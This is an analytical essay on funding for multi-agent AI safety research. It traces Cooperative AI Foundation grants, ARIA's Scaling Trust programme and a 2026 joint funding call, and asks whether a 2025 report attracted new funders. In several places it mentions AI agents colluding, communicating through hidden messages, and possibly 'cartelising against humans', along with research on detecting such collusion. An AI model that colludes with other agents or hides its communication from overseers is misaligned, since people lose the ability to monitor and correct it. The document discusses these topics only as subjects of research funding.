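In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The partners were Google DeepMind, Google's charity Google.org, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. None of the four gave astronomical suffering as a reason. We would expect this if the move from s-risks to general welfare and safety had attracted new funders. But the first large pledge came almost four years before the 2025 report, and by 2026 there were other reasons in the news to worry about AI agents.

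### Pledges, awards and budgets

It is easy to count the same money twice, because a donor promises it to a foundation, the foundation awards it to a university, and a joint programme may later include it in a headline figure. The table lists these stages separately.

| Date | Source and recipient | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Center on Emerging Risk Research to the Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million | Pledge |
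| September 2021 | Center on Emerging Risk Research to Carnegie Mellon University | $3 million | Pledge |
| 2021 to 2024 | Cooperative AI Foundation, first list of 12 grants | $2,722,119, £176,370 and €172,000 | Awards |
| 2024 | Cooperative AI Foundation, all new grants that year | £657,000 | Awards that overlap with the lists |
| To July 2025 | Cooperative AI Foundation, second list of five grants | $364,681, £74,344 and 1,012,830 Swedish kronor | Awards |
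| 2026 | ARIA's Scaling Trust programme | Nearly £50 million | Budget |
| June 2026 | Joint call by the Foundation and its four partners | Up to $10 million | Ceiling |

The Center on Emerging Risk Research, later Polaris Ventures and now Macroscopic Ventures, made both 2021 pledges. The EA Forum's page on the funder, *Polaris Ventures* (2023), reports the $3 million pledge to Carnegie Mellon to help set up Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. It puts the funder's assets at around $200 million in July 2022, so the pledges came to about 9% of that. The Cooperative AI Foundation separately gave the lab $500,000, but that money probably came out of the $15 million, so we shouldn't add it to the pledges.

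The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) listed twelve grants in December 2024, worth about $3.1 million at the exchange rates of the time. In July 2025 it added five worth about $570,000, and it had made four more that year but not yet published them. The 17 listed grants come to about $3.7 million, or a quarter of the original pledge. The Foundation may have spent some of the rest, since it also pays for staff, summer schools, contests and fellowships. The lists give the size of each award, not the amount paid so far, and some of the grants run until 2026 or 2027.

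The £657,000 that Tilli reports for 2024 is harder to match to the lists. Five grants on the first list began that year and total about $1.5 million, nearly twice as much, though the Foundation had presumably approved some of them in 2023. Two grants on the second list also began in 2024. Adding the £657,000 to the lists would count some projects twice.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones. At those limits, $10 million would pay for 33 smaller projects or ten larger ones. But $10 million is the maximum, and the terms in the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* don't specify each partner's share. The partners may fund projects separately or together. Schmidt Sciences normally funds long projects one year at a time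 and doesn't guarantee the later years, so an announced award may not be paid in full.

Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The latest post listed on the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog is from 9 September, and the list includes no awards. The call changed what researchers could apply for, but it hasn't yet been shown to have funded any research.

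### How large is the increase?

The Foundation's grants show no obvious jump after the 2025 report. It awarded £657,000 (about $840,000) in 2024. The three grants on the second list that began in 2025 are worth about $205,000, but four others were still unpublished, so the 2025 total could have been higher or lower than the 2024 total.

More people are applying for the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowships, but slightly fewer are receiving them. According to the Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 240 people applied and 14 got a place. For the previous group, Tilli reported 150 applications and 16 places. The announcement describes the increase in applications as 35%, but an increase from 150 to 240 is 60%, so the Foundation must have counted the earlier applications in two different ways.

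The Foundation also seems to have depended mainly on one donor for its first five years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (spring 2026) still described the Foundation as backed by the $15 million pledge and asked the successful candidate to build "a diversified funding base".

The increase therefore comes from new funders, and its size depends mostly on whether ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is included. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at nearly £50 million (well over $60 million). ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million, so one large grant could exceed everything on the Foundation's first list.

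The programme is about how agents with different owners can make deals without having to trust each other. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), which sets out the reasoning, starts from *transaction costs*, the time and money people spend finding each other and negotiating and enforcing agreements. One example is a delivery van that pays residents for the pollution it causes on their street.

Suppose a council has closed a street to vans. A van that drove down it would do 2p worth of harm to each of 50 households, or £1 in total, and would save the delivery company £3. If the company paid each household 4p, every household would gain 2p and the company would gain £1. Nobody would draw up 50 contracts for such small gains, but the deal would go ahead if software agents could agree and enforce the terms for a fraction of a penny.

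With the street closed, everyone misses an outcome they would all prefer, which Hammond and colleagues would call conflict. By that definition, ARIA is spending a lot on preventing conflict. But ARIA doesn't describe the problem that way, and most people would think of the work as improving markets.

The first teams include one that embeds watermarks in robots' movements, one that supplies data from automated manufacturing and one that studies whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself. This research could help agents make credible commitments, which the 2025 report calls for. It could also help them collude, and ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography might let them "collude and cartelise against humans". In the same document, ARIA lists hidden communication between agents among the new capabilities that interest it, whereas Hammond and colleagues discuss such communication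 mainly as a way to collude.

I would count Scaling Trust as related work and leave it out of the multi-agent safety total, so new funding comes to at most $10 million.

Even some of that money may come from existing budgets. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the call as advancing Scaling Trust and two programmes that Schmidt Sciences already ran, so ARIA's share could be part of the £50 million.

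Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, had £27 million for about 60 projects in early 2026. That is more than three times the ceiling of the joint call, and the project is only one of the funds that pay for alignment research. We can't determine from these figures what share of all AI safety funding goes to multi-agent work, which would also depend on what companies spend on their own research.

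### What the earlier grants were for

If the 2025 report had redirected money, we might see it in the kinds of failure that grants address. The table uses the report's definitions to sort the 17 listed grants by the main subject of their published descriptions: miscoordination (agents with a common objective), conflict (agents whose interests partly clash), or collusion (detecting or preventing unwanted cooperation). A grant is listed under "none" if its description is too broad to classify, or if the research isn't mainly about interactions involving AI agents that pursue their own interests or their principals'.

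| Category | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | 1 | 0 |
| Conflict | 7 | 3 |
| Collusion | 0 | 0 |
| None | 4 | 2 |

The conflict grants make up about half the money. They include funding for a contest in which agents had to bargain with unfamiliar partners, a project on how self-interested agents develop norms for sharing resources, and one on measuring cooperation between competing algorithms. The only miscoordination grant funds Joseph Halpern's work at Cornell on how agents form and signal a shared intention.

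Some of these classifications are debatable. A New York University project counts as conflict because it tests whether agents can withstand exploitation, which only makes sense if interests clash, but it also helps agents learn a new team's conventions, which sounds like miscoordination. The Carnegie Mellon laboratory isn't assigned to any category because it aims to prevent "catastrophic cooperation failure" of any kind, although much of its research concerns conflict. Moving either grant would still leave conflict as the largest of the three categories.

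The Foundation was thus mostly funding research on conflict before anyone there had published the taxonomy, though it didn't sort its grants that way. The second list is closer to the suffering-focused agenda than the first. It includes £74,344 for the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how AI systems might acquire goals such as spite, and 639,830 kronor for Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University to measure AI systems' capacity for coercion. Five grants are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that a broader public case had led the Foundation to stop funding these topics.

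The grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk also shows how the reframing could help suffering-focused research. Its description mentions spite and cooperative dispositions, so someone could approve the grant without having any view on s-risks. But Macroscopic Ventures has funded both organisations, and if the £74,344 came from its 2021 pledge, the new framing only brought the Center money from a donor it already had.

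### What the joint call asks for

The June 2026 announcement lists four priorities: realistic environments for testing agents, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure that agents use to deal with each other, and oversight of large groups of agents. It does not name conflict or collusion as a priority.

The full call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is more specific. Schmidt Sciences asks for ways to detect collusion, including hidden messages between agents, and for mechanisms to prevent it. Miscoordination appears once, as a problem that might be reduced by revealing the right information to the right agents. Conflict appears only in a summary of the 2025 report, alongside collusion and three of the seven risk factors. Threats appear briefly among the dangers of letting one agent act for another.

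The call still covers some of what the report calls conflict. It invites research on credible commitments, reputation and settling disputes, all of which could help agents with different interests reach a deal. But it organises this work by the tools researchers would build, so an applicant could propose a better reputation system without asking which of the three failures it would prevent.

The clearest change is in funding for work on collusion. None of the 17 earlier grants was mainly about it, but the call lists detecting it as a separate topic. One of the Foundation's 2026 fellows studies how agents coordinate covertly, and another is building decoy agents to probe for collusion. This fits the greater prominence Hammond and colleagues gave to unwanted cooperation. But researchers, including Hammond, had already published experiments on hidden messages in 2024, so interest in collusion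 was growing before their report.

The call also leaves out a lot of work that the Foundation used to fund. It excludes projects mainly meant to help people cooperate, such as the Foundation's $213,707 grant to Harvard for AI that supports humanitarian negotiators. Helping people cooperate was one of the three kinds of work in the 2021 *Nature* commentary. Non-technical studies like SIPRI's are out of scope too. Researchers who use simple games must show how their results would carry over to realistic agents with tools and lasting memories, which would be hard for some of the older projects.

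A project on spite could qualify for funding from Schmidt Sciences, which invites research on how training data affects an agent's willingness to cooperate. The project would have to test the effect on a whole group of agents, though, because the call for proposals excludes work limited to one agent or a pair. The call is mainly about large populations of agents, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk was especially worried about threats between a few very powerful systems. More funding for multi-agent safety therefore doesn't necessarily mean more funding for the problem that first worried the Center.

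### Did the report bring in the new funders?

The call provides the best evidence that the reframing caused the change in funding. It lists the 2025 report as one of three papers that inspired it, and cites the report for the claim that making individual models safe is insufficient. It also argues, much as Hammond and colleagues do, that market forces will solve some multi-agent problems but not others.

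However, the Cooperative AI Foundation published the report and helped issue the call. Lewis Hammond, the report's lead author, is the Foundation's research director and signed the announcement, so we should expect the call to resemble the report. The resemblance shows that the partners were willing to endorse the argument publicly, but not that they contributed because of it.

The partners' separate statements are more informative. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason, that most safety tests examine one model at a time although groups of agents can behave in unexpected ways. It credits its own 2025 research with establishing a framework for understanding these interactions, and doesn't mention the Foundation's report. The call's other two inspirations are also the partners' own work. One is Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, which considers whether very capable AI could emerge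 from networks of less capable agents, and the other is ARIA's case for Scaling Trust.

ARIA argues that multi-agent settings receive too little attention compared with single agents and alignment, which is close to the report's position. Its long list of sources doesn't include the report, but it does include Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* and the 2024 experiments on hidden messages, and ARIA thanks Hammond for his contributions. ARIA also invited Christian Schroeder de Witt to speak about multi-agent security at a workshop in October 2025, while it was designing the programme. Several years earlier, a Foundation grant had helped pay for his research post at Oxford.

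The Foundation may therefore have influenced ARIA more through people than through the taxonomy. That would still be a good return on a grant of £166,370, but it could have happened without the 2025 report. Between November 2025 and February 2026, ARIA also demoted game theory from a core part of its research programme to a topic of interest. That would be a strange choice if ARIA had come to the subject mainly because of the report's argument about incentives.

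Google DeepMind needed an introduction even less, since most of the 2020 agenda's authors worked there. One of them, Thore Graepel, had recently returned to the company when he joined the Cooperative AI Foundation's board, according to the Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. These connections make cooperation between the two organisations unsurprising, but also make it hard to tell which influenced the other.

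Funding contributed to the reframing. The Center on Emerging Risk Research's 2021 pledge paid for a foundation whose staff organised the 2025 report and helped arrange the 2026 call. Because the pledge helped pay for the report, the report can't have caused the pledge. The 2020 agenda's broader argument came out before the pledge and might have caused it, but the funder was close enough to suffering-focused work that it may not have needed a broader argument.

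These companies and philanthropists had paid for multi-agent research before the 2026 call. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million. One was studying how to oversee networks of agents without central control, and another how agents built on language models regulate each other through sanctions. Google and Schmidt Sciences were among the fund's backers. The announcement is undated but mentions an event from June 2025. If it appeared later that year, the fund had invited the proposals in late 2024, before the report came out. These are only two projects out of 11, and the backers didn't necessarily choose them for their multi-agent content, but they show that such research could get funding without the taxonomy.

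### Deployment and other explanations

Companies' rush to use AI agents would have given funders a reason to act even if nobody had written the report. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that 97 companies joined the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent infrastructure, within three months of its creation. Google DeepMind justifies the call by predicting that millions of agents from different organisations will soon interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation told prospective chief executives that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected.

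Deployment explains the timing of the joint call better than its content. Most groups of agents in use today work for a single company or person, as the call acknowledges, and a funder guided only by deployment might have started with those. The call instead focuses on agents with different principals and rules out solutions that rely on one party controlling all the agents. That choice seems to reflect the ideas of people who had been thinking about cooperation for years. Hammond and colleagues were among them, as were the researchers behind the 2020 agenda and Google DeepMind's later work.

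The partners announced the call on 11 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted it. But applicants had until 8 August, so the attack may have changed what they proposed, and it could influence which proposals the partners choose. If the awards favour research on collusion, the attack will explain that at least as well as the report does.

Funders may also have been spending more on AI safety of every kind. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA both support the Alignment Project, which isn't specifically about multi-agent risks. Suppose a funder's safety budget rises from $20 million to $60 million, and its spending on multi-agent research rises from $1 million to $3 million. Multi-agent researchers would have three times as much money, but their share would still be 5%. The increase would be due to whatever persuaded the funder to care about AI safety, and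 the taxonomy might have made no difference.

The report probably influenced how the joint call describes the problem, and it may have helped to focus the call on agents with different principals. But there is little evidence that any of the new partners would have stayed away without it. It is also doubtful that these funders joined because the case no longer rested on s-risks. They would probably have been reluctant to sponsor a call about astronomical suffering, but ARIA came to the subject through economics and cryptography, and Google DeepMind came to it through machine learning. Neither seems to have considered the suffering-focused case and then changed its mind when it heard a more acceptable one.

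### What evidence would settle the matter?

The funders' internal records would help most. If Schmidt Sciences staff proposed a multi-agent programme in a memo from early 2025 and gave the report as their reason, that would be much stronger evidence than a citation in a jointly written call. A plan for the programme from 2024 would be evidence against the report having prompted it. It would also help to know who approached whom, since a foundation has a different kind of influence when it brings a finished proposal to its partners than when they invite it to join.

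Comparing multi-agent safety with a similar field could help separate the report's effect on funding from that of deployment. The ideal field would have grown in importance as companies adopted agents, but without a prominent taxonomy to promote it. Suppose that field's funding tripled between 2024 and 2026, while funding for multi-agent safety quadrupled from $1 million to $4 million. Deployment and general enthusiasm for AI safety would probably have raised multi-agent safety funding to $3 million anyway. The remaining $1 million would be due to the report and anything else specific to the field.

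Such a field is hard to find. Research on protecting individual agents from malicious instructions has grown for some of the same reasons, but security researchers have many taxonomies of their own. Funding for small fields is also uneven, so one grant from ARIA could make either field appear to have doubled.

Showing that the reframing itself affected funding requires evidence of how funders responded to the same research under different descriptions. If a funder had rejected a project on threats when applicants justified it by s-risks, then accepted much the same project when they appealed to safety, the description would clearly have mattered. The 2026 awards could provide weaker evidence. If Schmidt Sciences or Google.org funds research on spite or extortion, funders outside the suffering-focused community will be supporting work on problems that community first raised. If the awards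 go only to test environments, reputation systems and monitoring tools, the new funders will have adopted the general subject but left those problems to their existing donors.
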